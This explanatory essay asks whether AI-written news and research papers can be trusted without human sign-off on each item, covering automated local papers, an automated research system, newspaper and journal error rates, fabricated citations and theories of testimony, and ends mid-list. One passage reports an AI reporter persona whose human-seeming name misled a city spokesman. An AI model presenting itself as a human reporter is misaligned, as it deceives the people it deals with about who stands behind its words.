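# Trusting AI-Written News and Scientific Papers Without Human Sign-Off on Each Item

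## What would publishing without human sign-off mean?

Per-item sign-off means that a named person reads a particular news story or scientific paper before publication, approves it and takes responsibility for it. News stories and papers are usually published this way. In a newsroom, that person is normally an editor. Scientists sign off on their own papers, and journals add outside reviewers. The chairman of arXiv, the largest host of papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, holds that authors bear "full responsibility" for what appears under their names, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026).

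Software can now do most of the work that leads up to that approval. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, summarise and answer questions. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a computer for running code. Several agents together can find a subject, collect material, write drafts and check one another's work. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets up such a system and publishes what it produces, then decides whether anybody reads the result before publication. Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, cites a database of about 30 outlets that have built their work around AI from the start. Some of these outlets have editors review every story, while others leave almost the whole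 process to machines.

### A council meeting

Town councils meet in public, often for hours, and local papers lack the staff to attend most meetings. Paul Allen, a co-founder of the genealogy company Ancestry.com, runs a site called Citizen Portal that collects transcripts of these meetings. In October 2026 he launched Daily News, which turns the transcripts into local papers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating Local News* counted 45 such papers in December. Thirty-four had a human editor, and the other eleven carried a notice that the paper "has no local editor yet".

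In an ordinary newsroom, an editor picks a meeting to cover, a reporter attends it and writes the story, and the editor checks the draft and releases it. In an automated edition, software searches transcripts and government documents for something notable. AI tools then write the article, using the transcript as evidence, and it appears under the name of a desk, such as the business desk, with no reporter's byline. After publication, the company uses an AI system to score each article internally for newsworthiness, sources cited and political leaning, none of which directly measures whether the article is right.

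Choosing what to cover is an easy stage to overlook because it leaves no mark on the text. Detroit One Million, a local site, searched for the name of a woman who often speaks at Detroit City Council and found a Citizen Portal story about her at the top of the results. According to the headline, the meeting had "erupted". Detroit One Million's writer called the episode a trivial debate between public commenters that had turned into an argument between two council members over what people may say during public comment. An editor who knew the council might have decided not to cover it.

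Errors can also enter at different points. Civic Sunlight, a service in Maine, sends out entirely AI-written newsletters about council meetings. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025) describes two of its mistakes. In one, the software transcribed the name of Megunticook Lake incorrectly, so the evidence was faulty before any writing began. The second mistake was worse. A newsletter for Concord, New Hampshire, reported that the council had approved money for two projects, but no such vote took place. The council had only discussed one project and had funded the other years earlier. This is a hallucination, a statement, quotation or reference that a model produces with no basis in any source. The founders responded by bringing in journalists from a local news organisation.

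Most people would expect a human to handle corrections, but an AI agent handled one at The Dissent, a site that one man runs in his spare time. In July 2026 a spokesman for the city of Vallejo, California, wrote to the agent, a reporter named Devon Park, about a mistake in a story on graffiti removal. Park replied the same day that the story was fixed, asked for details of the programme's funding and offered to talk by phone. Mission Local reported that the spokesman learned Park was an AI only when the site's owner wrote to him later.

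### A machine-learning paper

Research on AI is well suited to automation because many of its experiments consist entirely of running code. The company Analemma built a Fully Automated Research System (FARS) and ran it for 417 hours from February 12, 2026. It produced 166 papers at about $1,120 each. One paper reports the negative result that correcting a language model's bias towards certain positions in its input does not by itself explain why a technique called Attention Sorting works.

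A scientist or a supervisor would normally choose such a question. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people supplied nine broad topics and AI agents chose the questions. One agent read the literature and drafted proposals, another criticized the weak ones, and an evaluating agent accepted each proposal, rejected it or sent it back. If a proposal kept failing, the system eventually went ahead with the best draft it had. More than half of the papers (94) fell outside the nine topics.

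To gather the evidence, a planning agent first broke the proposal into an ordered list of experiments, so that the system would not rush through the study in one attempt or declare it finished too early. An experiment agent then ran them one at a time, after a separate agent had compared its plan with the proposal. In a laboratory, graduate students and their supervisors do this work, and they notice when a result looks odd.

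One agent decided what the results allowed the paper to claim, and another wrote the prose. Automated checks compared the numbers with the saved outputs and screened for faulty citations. Co-authors would ordinarily read the manuscript next, but FARS had none. The finished papers went onto a public web page, and the code and logs went into a public archive.

Analemma did require human review for a small subset of papers that it also submitted to arXiv. The reviewers checked facts, citations and consistency with the underlying files, but did not change the ideas or reported results. Volunteer experts examined the wider collection some weeks after the run. They wrote 282 reviews covering 140 papers, and 26 papers received no review. Tang and colleagues released the papers along with most of the reviews, which lets readers see the objections but does not correct the papers.

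AI can write an entire paper while people still decide whether to submit or publish it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project, The AI Scientist, a system that also goes from idea to finished manuscript. The team picked the most promising outputs at each stage, but nobody altered the text, code or ideas. The team then submitted three papers to a conference workshop, with the organisers' consent. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as it had decided in advance to do with every submission.

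### The reader, the name and the operator

"No human sign-off" can mean that nobody reads the item before release, that no named person answers for it, or, more radically, that no person or organisation answers for the system. Each of these can happen without the others.

A story can carry a person's byline without that person having approved it. Ryan Merket, founder of the American technology news outlet RuntimeWire, puts his byline on every story because, he told Kahn, he is the one who answers for all of them. But he made the final decision to publish on roughly six in ten stories, according to the outlet's own figure, cited in Forward Future's *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans*. At Daily News, by contrast, an editor may read and rework an article that carries only the name of a desk, and the site does not have to name the editor elsewhere.

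Under the serious proposals, no human reads each item before publication, and sometimes no person's name appears on it, but a person or company still operates the system. That operator chose the sources, wrote the rules, pays for the computers, and can stop or repair the system. A text with no identifiable operator is a harder case, much closer to an anonymous leaflet.

### Four arrangements

Operators who use agents can place human readers in four ways.

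| Arrangement | What people read before release | What people read after release |
|---|---|---|
| Every item reviewed | Everything | Items that draw complaints |
| Only flagged items reviewed | Items that a rule or a model marks as risky or doubtful | Items that draw complaints, and perhaps the unflagged rest |
| Samples reviewed after release | Nothing | A selection of published items, and items that draw complaints |
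| None reviewed | Nothing | At most, items that draw complaints |

Mediahuis, a Belgian publisher with around 25 titles, is trying out full review. AI agents write, edit, fact-check and legally check routine news, and a person always checks the finished story, as Tobitt reports in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out 'first-line' news reporting*. How much that final check guarantees depends on what the person does. Coastside News in California gets its council reports from an AI service. Its chief executive told News Machines that editing mostly meant checking the spelling of names, and that readers who had attended the meetings supplied further corrections. At a site called Acutus, a human carried out one of the five steps in the review. The whole process took a median of 44 seconds, according to Futurism.

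Reviewing only flagged items saves labour, but any error the flag misses is published unchecked. RuntimeWire's agents publish a story without Merket's prior review when they judge its legal risk to be low. A false report that a council had funded a sports field would probably pass such a test, since it defames nobody. Research papers need similar triage. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) presents a visual tool for deciding which machine-written papers most need an expert's attention, and tries it on 103 FARS papers that an automated reviewer had already scored.

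Sampling after release can show how a system performs across its whole output, but it cannot protect the first readers of a bad item. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, says in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* that 10,000 translated texts can show whether a system favours male pronouns, which a single text cannot. To estimate an error rate, the operator needs an audit sample, meaning items chosen at random. The FARS reviewers picked papers that matched their own fields and interests, so their verdicts are not a random sample, although they cover most of the collection.

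Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, publishes stories without human review. Its publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not select, read or approve stories before they appear. Separate AI verifiers check each article and can block it. The site's charter bans all crime and court reporting, as well as medical advice.

### What it means to answer for an error

The Concord newsletter helps to distinguish several terms for responsibility that people often use interchangeably. Answerability is the ability to explain, defend, correct or withdraw a claim when it is challenged. If a resident writes in to object that the council never approved the money, someone has to check the recording and, finding no vote, change the text. Editorial responsibility is broader and begins earlier, because it is the ultimate responsibility for what a publication selects and publishes. A person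 or organisation can hold it without having seen the disputed sentence.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that a publication causes. If a builder had lost money by relying on the report, a court might have to decide whether anyone owed compensation. Accountability, the loosest of these terms, means that others can demand an explanation and impose consequences, legal or otherwise. CERN Courier (2026) reported that arXiv can suspend authors for a year if their papers contain plain evidence of unchecked machine output, such as citations to nonexistent papers. This penalty holds authors accountable without involving a court or awarding damages.

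The Dissent's agent did part of what answerability requires when it accepted a correction and changed the story. Whether software can answer for a claim as fully as people expect of one another is a philosophical question. In practice, if the agent had refused, the spokesman would have needed to find the owner.

### Authority, and the trust that follows it

*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) offers a way to describe which parts of editorial authority shift when agents take over editorial work. Drawing on 209 sources from journalism studies and computing, it treats editorial authority as a combination of decision rights, epistemic warrant and responsibility. Decision rights are the power to choose what gets published and how to order and frame it. Epistemic warrant means that others accept one's claims to knowledge as legitimate, and it rests on professional credentials,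 habits of verification and the conventions of the written form. Responsibility means that someone can be held to account for the outcome.

In a traditional newsroom the same people hold more or less all of these, so nobody has much reason to distinguish them, but using agents separates them. At Redazione Zero the software has the decision rights over each day's stories and Salmeri keeps the responsibility. He told Kahn, "The decisions are taken by the system; the consequences are borne by me." With The AI Scientist the decision rights stayed largely with the research team, while the workshop's reviewers, who knew that some submissions were machine-made but not which, judged whether the work was worth presenting. Sorrentino and colleagues are mainly worried about newsrooms that still have journalists, where they argue that a model's draft can shape the story so strongly that the journalist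 becomes a validator, accountable for a text he or she has had little control over. Their framework is an interpretation of a literature, not an experiment, and they acknowledge that other reviewers might have organised the material differently. It is still useful because it shows that keeping a person responsible does not settle who makes the decisions or why anyone should believe the result.

On this definition, epistemic warrant is the standing a source has with other people, which it may not have earned. Surveys and experiments can show whether people trust a source. Whether it deserves trust depends on how often it is right, what happens when it is wrong, and whether anyone can find out. Language models make it easier to confuse the two. Sorrentino and colleagues point out that in a newsroom, prose in the house style has usually been a sign that an editor has reviewed it, so it was reasonable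 to treat the style as evidence of checking. A model can reproduce the style when no checking has taken place.

Experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing when an AI system is wrong. The Reuters Institute describes a 2026 working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, who ran three studies with 1,372 participants. People adopted an AI system's answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong, and still became more confident. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an accurate report because a machine wrote it.

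## What does human sign-off do, and how well does it work?

An editor or author who approves a text is doing several jobs at once, which people seldom separate because the same person usually does them all. An operator who drops sign-off on each item gives up some of these jobs and has to do the rest another way, so it matters which ones sign-off does well.

### Five functions

The most familiar function is catching errors. Somebody reads the finished text, compares it with the evidence, and repairs or stops what is wrong.

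Sign-off may also make people more careful, because they expect to answer for the text. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) argues that authorship of a scientific paper used to signal seriousness, because even a plausible-looking paper took time, data and expertise. AI has made such papers easy to produce, while the work of checking them has fallen much less.

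When someone objects to a claim, a person who worked on the text can explain how it got there and correct it. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of AI failures in the trade publication Press Gazette, includes an example. The technology site Ars Technica discovered that one of its stories quoted a software engineer, Scott Shambaugh, saying things he had never said. The reporter was able to explain the error. After an AI tool refused to process Shambaugh's blog post, the reporter pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase in his notes, and used it as a quotation without checking the original. Ars Technica fired him and apologised to Shambaugh. Its guidelines now forbid staff to use AI to extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source.

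Sign-off also gives people who lose money or reputation through a false report a named person to complain about or sue. They can usually pursue the publisher too, so this function depends less than the others on a signature for each item.

Finally, readers take a name on an article to mean that somebody vouches for it. When critics noticed that the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller had used AI to write an opinion article for The Wall Street Journal, he replied, "My name is on the piece." But a name can also mislead. In September 2026 Cleveland.com put a reporter's byline on a story that appeared while she was on her honeymoon. She had not written or reviewed any of it, and readers had no way to tell until she complained in public.

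A signature can identify someone to blame for errors even if that person barely looked at the text, but catching errors takes close reading. In *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) fear that science is heading towards a state where researchers remain responsible for papers but lose intellectual ownership of them. Their opinion paper is deliberately exaggerated, but the danger is easy to recognise, because a researcher who did not do the thinking can accept the blame for a mistake and still be unable to explain it.

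### How often signed news is wrong

Newspaper error rates from before language models existed provide a baseline for estimating what sign-off achieves. The standard method, which dates from 1936, is to send each story to a source it cites and ask that person to mark the mistakes. Scott Maier of the University of Oregon published the largest such survey in 2005, and *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) gives its main figures. The researchers sent out 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers. Sources returned 3,287 and found at least one factual error in 48% of those. Misquotations appeared in 21% of stories, inaccurate headlines in 15% and wrong numbers in 13%. The sources rated the severity of the factual errors at 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

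Those stories had already been through sign-off. American newspapers traditionally had at least two full-time editors go over each story before publication, so the 48% is roughly what remained after editing. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl note that the figure rises to 61% if it includes complaints that a story was misleading, sensational or incomplete.

The people in a story can be unreliable judges of its accuracy. They may misremember, or object to a fair account that embarrasses them, and earlier research found that reporters often disputed the errors their sources alleged. A small Irish study avoided this problem by checking 54 newspaper items directly, and found that only 25 had no errors. Maier's data are also limited by their age, since they come from 2002 and 2003, according to the journalism magazine AJR, and newsrooms have changed a great deal since then. But the error rate had been fairly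 stable for decades. In Maier's table of eight surveys between 1936 and 2005, reproduced by Jonathan Stray, 41% to 61% of stories had errors.

The causes of these errors help explain why editors miss so many. Sources blamed the reporter's lack of understanding in about 26% of the flawed American stories, and deadline pressure in 19%. An editor can spot a misspelt street name or a sum that does not add up. But if a reporter has misunderstood a planning decision and described it fluently, the editor is unlikely to notice without checking the documents or phoning someone who was there.

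### Does a byline deter carelessness?

A penalty deters best when people expect to be caught. Maier's follow-up study, which Slate described in 2007, measured how often ten daily newspapers publicly admitted errors, using 3,600 of their local stories. About 69% of the stories' sources replied, and they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers ran corrections for 23 of those stories, less than 2%. The best paper corrected 4.2% of its flawed stories.

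Newspapers mostly did not hear about their mistakes. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier says that only about one source in ten told the newspaper about an error. Many of the others thought the error was too small to matter, and some thought complaining was futile or feared reprisals. Of the 130 sources who said they had reported an error, four got a published correction. Yet most American editors and reporters told survey researchers that a correction "always" follows when someone detects an error.

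A reporter whose byline sat above a mistake therefore had about a one in fifty chance of seeing it corrected in print. A byline could still deter mistakes, because a reporter may dread an angry phone call or a private rebuke, or may just care about being right. Maier also writes that error rates fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and when newsrooms hold people accountable for mistakes, though he gives no figures for either effect. If he is right, accountability works, but it requires somebody to follow up the errors, which a byline alone does not ensure.

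When newsrooms do trace an AI error to a person, the penalty can be severe, as the dismissal at Ars Technica shows. Science has been more lenient. Salatino and colleagues observe that authors whose papers contained invented references have been criticized but have faced few tangible consequences, though arXiv's one-year suspensions may begin to change that.

### How often signed research is wrong

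Published research has usually been approved by its authors and examined by outside reviewers, but mistakes can survive both checks. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 67 reports by independent teams on 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. The teams found at least one mistake in the computer code or mismatch in the statistics in about 63% of cases. Most of the affected articles had only minor problems, but in about 40% of them, or roughly a quarter of everything the teams examined, at least one problem could have changed an estimate, its statistical significance or its interpretation.

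The articles made up 44% of those eligible and were not a random sample, but sign-off ought to catch problems like these. Brodeur and colleagues think many could have been found before publication. The teams also compared articles with the analysis plans their authors had registered in advance, a check that requires only the two documents. The published analysis departed from the plan in 42 of 50 cases, and in 17 of those the authors disclosed none of the changes.

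Reviewers cannot detect some other flaws because the evidence is missing. SCORE, a research programme funded by the US Department of Defense, tested social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. When researchers repeated the original analysis for 143 papers, they got approximately the same result in 74% of cases and precisely the same result in 54%. The share with approximately the same result was 91% when they had both the data and the code, but 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

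Repeating an analysis on the same data doesn't show whether the finding would turn up again in new data. Psychology's difficulty replicating its findings drew wide attention after 2015 (Dolan, *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, 2026), and SCORE extended the test to five other fields. Tyner and 291 co-authors, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tried to replicate findings from 164 papers. About half (49.3%) produced a statistically significant result in the original direction. The median effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10.

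This result depends heavily on how one defines success, and thirteen definitions gave rates between 29% and 75%. A replication can also fail by chance or because the new study differs in some way that matters, so the result is not an error rate of 50%. López-Nicolás (2026) concludes in *Evaluation of replication success* that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite verdict.

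Even a diligent reviewer cannot know from a manuscript whether an effect will appear in new data, but people can predict this with some accuracy. In SCORE, people predicted which findings would replicate, through structured group discussion in one project and a betting market in another. By their best measures, the forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time. Three automated methods were not consistently effective, but the programme began in 2019, so their results provide little evidence about current language models. Experts can evidently find clues in a paper about whether it is true, and ordinary peer review does not seem to make full use of them.

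### Machine errors that people approved

Fabricated references are a convenient test of sign-off because anyone with a search engine can usually check whether a cited publication exists. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reports on a scan of 4,841 papers accepted by one of the most prestigious AI conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, used its software to flag references it could not trace, and its staff then checked those by hand. They confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

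Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted these references by how they went wrong. Sixty-six were complete inventions, and 27 mixed real details with false ones, such as a genuine list of authors attached to the wrong title. Four carried a working identifier that led to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked on the link would have found a real paper and might have checked no further. Other errors were obvious, such as a reference that gave its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others". The people who signed that paper could have caught the error by reading their own bibliography.

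Fabricated references became much more common between 2024 and 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops. The researchers used software to pick out suspicious entries among about 742,000 references, then checked by hand the 2,950 papers that contained them. In 2024, 20 papers had at least one fabricated reference. In 2025, 275 did, or 2.6% of that year's papers, and the proportion reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last conference of the year. These are minimum figures, because the researchers searched only some types of reference and did not count doubtful cases.

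Estimates from elsewhere differ a good deal. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found invalid references in 1.6% of 2025 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security. Russinovich and colleagues, cited in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), estimated that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at a leading security conference had at least two likely fabricated references. Some of the gap may come from the checking software, which can mistake a real but poorly indexed publication for an invented one. For example, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most suspicious references in computing education research were ordinary mistakes or harmless variants, and that 30, in 14 papers, were hallucinations.

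Not every fabricated reference comes from the author's own chatbot. Xu and colleagues found that an average of 0.9% of papers had invalid references between 2020 and 2024, and nonexistent sources had appeared in the literature well before that. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS fabrications to an early version of somebody else's paper. The sharp rise in 2025 is better evidence of machine involvement than any single reference. A false reference does show that several people approved a paper without checking one of the easiest things in it to check, though the paper's main result may still be true.

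Newsrooms have had similar failures with quotations. In April 2026 The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as calling politicians who switched parties "turncoats", which he had not said. An AI tool had presented its summary of his views as a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it against the speech. The Times published a correction more than two weeks later.

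The next month the Danish newspaper Berlingske suspended a journalist over an article with invented quotations and experts. The journalist had wanted an AI tool to summarise expert comments from an earlier Berlingske article, but the tool never received that article and made up the material. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs and corrected two more quotations. Its rules already required journalists to work through anything an AI tool produces.

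These cases show that errors get through, but not how often. An older case, from the American technology site CNET, does include a rate. CNET used an AI tool to draft 77 short explainers on personal finance. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After outsiders found errors in one story, CNET audited them all, and in January 2023 it issued corrections to 41, or 53%. According to the editor-inchief, a small number needed substantial correction, while others had faults such as transposed digits or incomplete company names. The 53% isn't directly comparable with Maier's 48%, because CNET's own staff checked its stories, while outside sources identified the errors in Maier's study. CNET also did not audit a matching set of stories that people had written unaided.

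### Automation bias

People tend to check a machine less carefully once it is usually right. Psychologists call this overreliance automation bias, and it affects experienced people too. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor and former chief executive of Mediahuis Ireland, used AI tools to summarise reports for his blog and trusted the summaries. A journalist at the Dutch paper he had once edited could not verify quotations in 15 of 53 posts.

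Experiments can separate this effect from plain carelessness because the researchers decide when the machine is wrong, as they did in the Wharton studies described earlier. The most troubling finding for editorial work is that confidence rose among people who followed wrong answers, since doubt prompts an editor to open the original document. The participants were not editors at work with their names at stake, so the size of the effect in a newsroom remains uncertain.

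Surveys suggest that researchers often skip checking references. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 usable responses from researchers, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting ready-made reference entries into papers without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not inspect references thoroughly. The sample is small, and people may understate their own negligence.

Skipping the check is sometimes reasonable. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 invalid references among 2.2 million, or about one in 3,000. A reviewer who looked up every reference would have to check about 90 papers, on average, to find one with an invalid entry. A team of 16 took about a month to check just the 2,530 references their software had flagged. Reviewers, who are mostly unpaid, are also getting busier. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that submissions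 to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025.

Because of automation bias, published work can get worse when the AI system improves, even if an editor still signs off on every story. Suppose a system makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 stories, and a wary editor catches eight of them, so two reach readers. The operator then installs a better system that makes serious errors in only four of every 100, but the editor has come to rely on it and catches just one, so three reach readers. Whether this happens in practice depends on how quickly editors become less vigilant as the system improves, which nobody can determine from the system's accuracy alone.

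### Was it sign-off that failed?

A defender of sign-off could fairly reply that in many of these cases people did it badly or not at all, so human review itself is not to blame. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list from an outside supplier that included books that do not exist. The newspaper's editorial team had never reviewed the list. Wired published an AI-fabricated story by a supposed freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard. It later admitted that the story had not had a proper fact-check or an edit by a more senior editor, though first-time contributors should generally get both.

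Editors also stop some suspect articles before publication. The Toronto magazine The Grind delayed an issue in 2025 after its editors noticed that a writer who had described two local restaurants in detail did not live in Canada. They checked their other commissions and found seven more articles that they strongly suspected were AI-written. Some of the supposed authors gave false phone numbers for people they claimed to have interviewed. At the Mississippi Free Press, an editor published one column by a fake author, became suspicious when the name on the invoice did not match, and withdrew three other columns before they ran.

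The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because operators have to choose between systems they can actually run. Human reviewers face deadlines, fall ill and have too many manuscripts to check. The Ars Technica reporter, for example, was working while unwell. If careful sign-off works but newsrooms and journals cannot sustain it, readers benefit only some of the time. The same standard has to apply to AI systems, which may also perform better in demonstrations than in routine use.

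A more serious difficulty is that lists of failures leave out the errors that reviewers caught. The catch rate is the share of incoming errors that reviewers stop. At NeurIPS, 53 papers with fabricated references got past the reviewers. Reviewers would have caught 9% of the affected papers if they had stopped five others, and 90% if they had stopped 500. We can't tell which from the published papers. Press Gazette's tracker has the same problem, and it also lacks a count of all the stories in which journalists used AI.

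Judging by the survey answers and the "Firstname Lastname" entry, reviewers probably catch only a small share of faulty references. That evidence is much weaker for the rest of peer review. A reviewer who ignores the bibliography may still notice a more serious problem, such as an experiment without a control group.

### Measuring the benefit

A randomised trial could settle much of this, and a newsroom that already uses AI to draft routine stories could run one. It would save every original draft, then randomly assign half to an editor for normal sign-off and leave the rest unedited. Auditors who did not know which drafts had been edited would check both groups against the recordings and documents, and grade how serious each error was. The difference in errors between the groups would be the net benefit of sign-off, after counting any mistakes that editors introduced. To protect readers,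 the newsroom could hold back the unedited drafts until the auditors had finished.

The rarer serious errors are, the more stories a trial of sign-off needs. If sign-off cut them from 10% of stories to 5%, a trial with about 430 stories in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. If it cut them from 2% to 1%, each group would need about 2,300. Auditing that many stories would be a lot of work for one local paper, but several newsrooms could share it.

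A newsroom could measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors in some drafts and removing them before release. It could also test its own editors for automation bias by showing one group a planted error in every fifth draft and another group one in every fiftieth. If the second group missed a larger share, the newsroom could estimate how quickly its editors' vigilance fades as errors become rarer. Testing deterrence would require a different comparison, made before anyone edits the text. Some reporters would know that their names would appear on their stories and that someone would follow up any errors, while others would not. Auditors would then compare the two groups' first drafts.

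Conferences could use their existing records to measure how often reviewers catch fabricated references. GPTZero scanned 700,000 references in papers submitted to another AI conference, ICLR 2026, and flagged about 9,000 for manual checking, according to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026). Organisers could confirm which of these were fabricated, then check whether reviewers objected to the papers containing them, whether the references were the reason, and whether the papers were accepted.

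Any such trial should include a group in which the money for human sign-off pays for automated checks instead. Software can screen a paper for fabricated references for a few cents. For that job, a human reader would be worth the cost only if they did better than the software or found errors it misses.

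## Can a source that cannot answer for its words deserve trust?

Suppose a newsroom ran that trial and found that automated checks caught as many errors as its editors did. Some philosophers would still object to stories that no person had read. On their view a report needs a speaker who answers for it, and a low error rate is no substitute. The objection fits into a short argument:

1. Accepting a report on someone's word depends on that person standing behind it.
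2. An AI system cannot stand behind anything.
3. So nobody can accept a report on an AI system's word.

The conclusion follows, but it does not show that an unreviewed AI newspaper deserves no trust. People believe many things without taking anybody's word for them, including the temperature on a thermometer. A critic would also have to show that readers have no other good reason to believe the newspaper, and that no person or company takes responsibility for it in the machine's place.

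### Taking someone's word

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any case in which people learn something by being told it. One account treats testimony as a kind of evidence, so that a neighbour's remark that it is raining supports a belief in rain much as wet umbrellas would. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, rejects this account and distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. On his view, called the assurance view, a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the listener a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence.

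One of the main arguments for the assurance view of testimony comes from what people do when someone challenges them. In *Assurance views of testimony*, Nickel imagines learning from a friend, Frost, that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If a third person doubts this, Nickel can say that Frost told him instead of searching the shelves, and Frost then has to produce the reasons. Philosophers call this passing the buck. They argue that it would make little sense if Frost's words were only evidence, because people who draw conclusions from evidence have to defend those conclusions themselves. A resident of Concord who repeated the AI newsletter's report of a council vote could have passed the buck to the newsletter's founders, who were able to check the recording, but passing it to the language model would have achieved nothing.

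The main difficulty for the assurance view is that vouching for a claim does not make it true. Nickel borrows an example in which Henrik asks Serena whether some leftovers are still edible. Her assurance is worth having only if she is honest and can tell good food from bad. But then Henrik's reason to believe her seems to come entirely from her honesty and competence, not from her assurance.

Defenders of the view reply with an example in which Henrik has a device that reads Serena's mind and shows that she believes the leftovers are fine. He might still hesitate, because he recently had food poisoning and his standards are stricter than hers. When Serena tells him that the food is safe, she can take his standards into account, which the device does not do. So an assurance can add to honesty and competence by fitting the claim to what the listener needs it for.

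That is a real benefit, but it does not seem to require a person to read each item. Because a newspaper has thousands of readers with different needs, it can only set general standards, such as stricter checks for an accusation than for a restaurant opening. An operator can write such standards into an AI system's rules.

Vouching may also make speakers more careful, since they know listeners can confront them about mistakes. The newspaper surveys suggest this effect is weaker in print than in conversation, because even the people a story cites seldom report its errors.

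A reader also has to be able to tell that somebody is vouching for the words. *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, a response to Moran, points out that listeners use evidence to work out whether a speaker is taking responsibility. The Vallejo spokesman relied on Devon Park's name and offer of a phone call, and they misled him. An outlet that invents reporters gives readers false evidence that someone has vouched for its stories.

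### Trust and reliance

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that scientists, too, must rely on trust, because very often they can't check one another's results. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes the view that grew out of his work. Research teams divide their labour, and often no member has the expertise to check what another has done. Either only the team as a whole knows the result, or each member knows it partly by trusting colleagues. Peer review and careful record-keeping make this trust less risky, but they also require trust, because they depend on honest records and conscientious reviewers.

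Koskinen takes her idea of trust from Annette Baier, who distinguished it from reliance. Someone we trust can betray us, but something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. A physicist has a grievance against a colleague who invents data. If a voltmeter gives a false reading, the physicist may have a grievance against the manufacturer, but hardly against the voltmeter.

Scientists have always relied on instruments they did not understand. On the accepted view, as Koskinen reconstructs it, this was acceptable as long as somebody understood each instrument and could answer for it. People who cross a bridge, for example, are trusting its engineers. Many AI systems don't meet this condition because even their developers cannot follow how they reach a result. In one experiment, researchers designed a small printed patch that makes image classifiers report a toaster, almost regardless of what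 else is in the picture. They had a theory about why it worked, but the reason is not entirely clear. Koskinen also criticizes philosophers, because their explanation of why scientists may depend on one another doesn't fit with their explanation of why scientists may depend on reliable software.

Baier's distinction between trust and reliance matters less than it first appears to a reader deciding whether to believe an AI-written paper, because it does not make trust a better guide to the truth. A trusted friend can betray someone whose thermometer has never given a wrong reading. Some of the trust that scientists place in colleagues protects them against dishonesty, and readers of machine-written research can place that part of their trust in the operator.

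Another part of this trust is harder to redirect. Researchers constantly make value judgments, such as how strong the evidence must be before they report a harmful side effect, and their colleagues have to trust them to make acceptable ones. In the FARS project, agents decided what each paper could claim from its results. An operator can set a general threshold for such decisions, but many arise only mid-study, when no person is looking.

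### A record instead of a promise

Philosophers in a different tradition doubt that a source must stand behind its claims to deserve trust. According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. One excellent cup might be luck, but if a reliable machine made it, the next cup will probably be good too.

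Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations, which raise a problem familiar from AI. A simulation performs so many steps that no human could check them all in a working life. Following Paul Humphreys, Durán and Formanek call such a process essentially epistemically opaque. If justification required checking every step, nobody would be entitled to believe a weather forecast. Under their alternative, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a simulation that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

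Since nobody can establish reliability by looking inside, the grounds for it have to come from outside. Durán and Formanek name four:

- Verification and validation: verification tests whether the program correctly implements the underlying mathematical model, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness: researchers ask whether quite different models give the same result. One group compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one built from populations linked by travel.
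- Track record: the history of successes and failures with similar methods.
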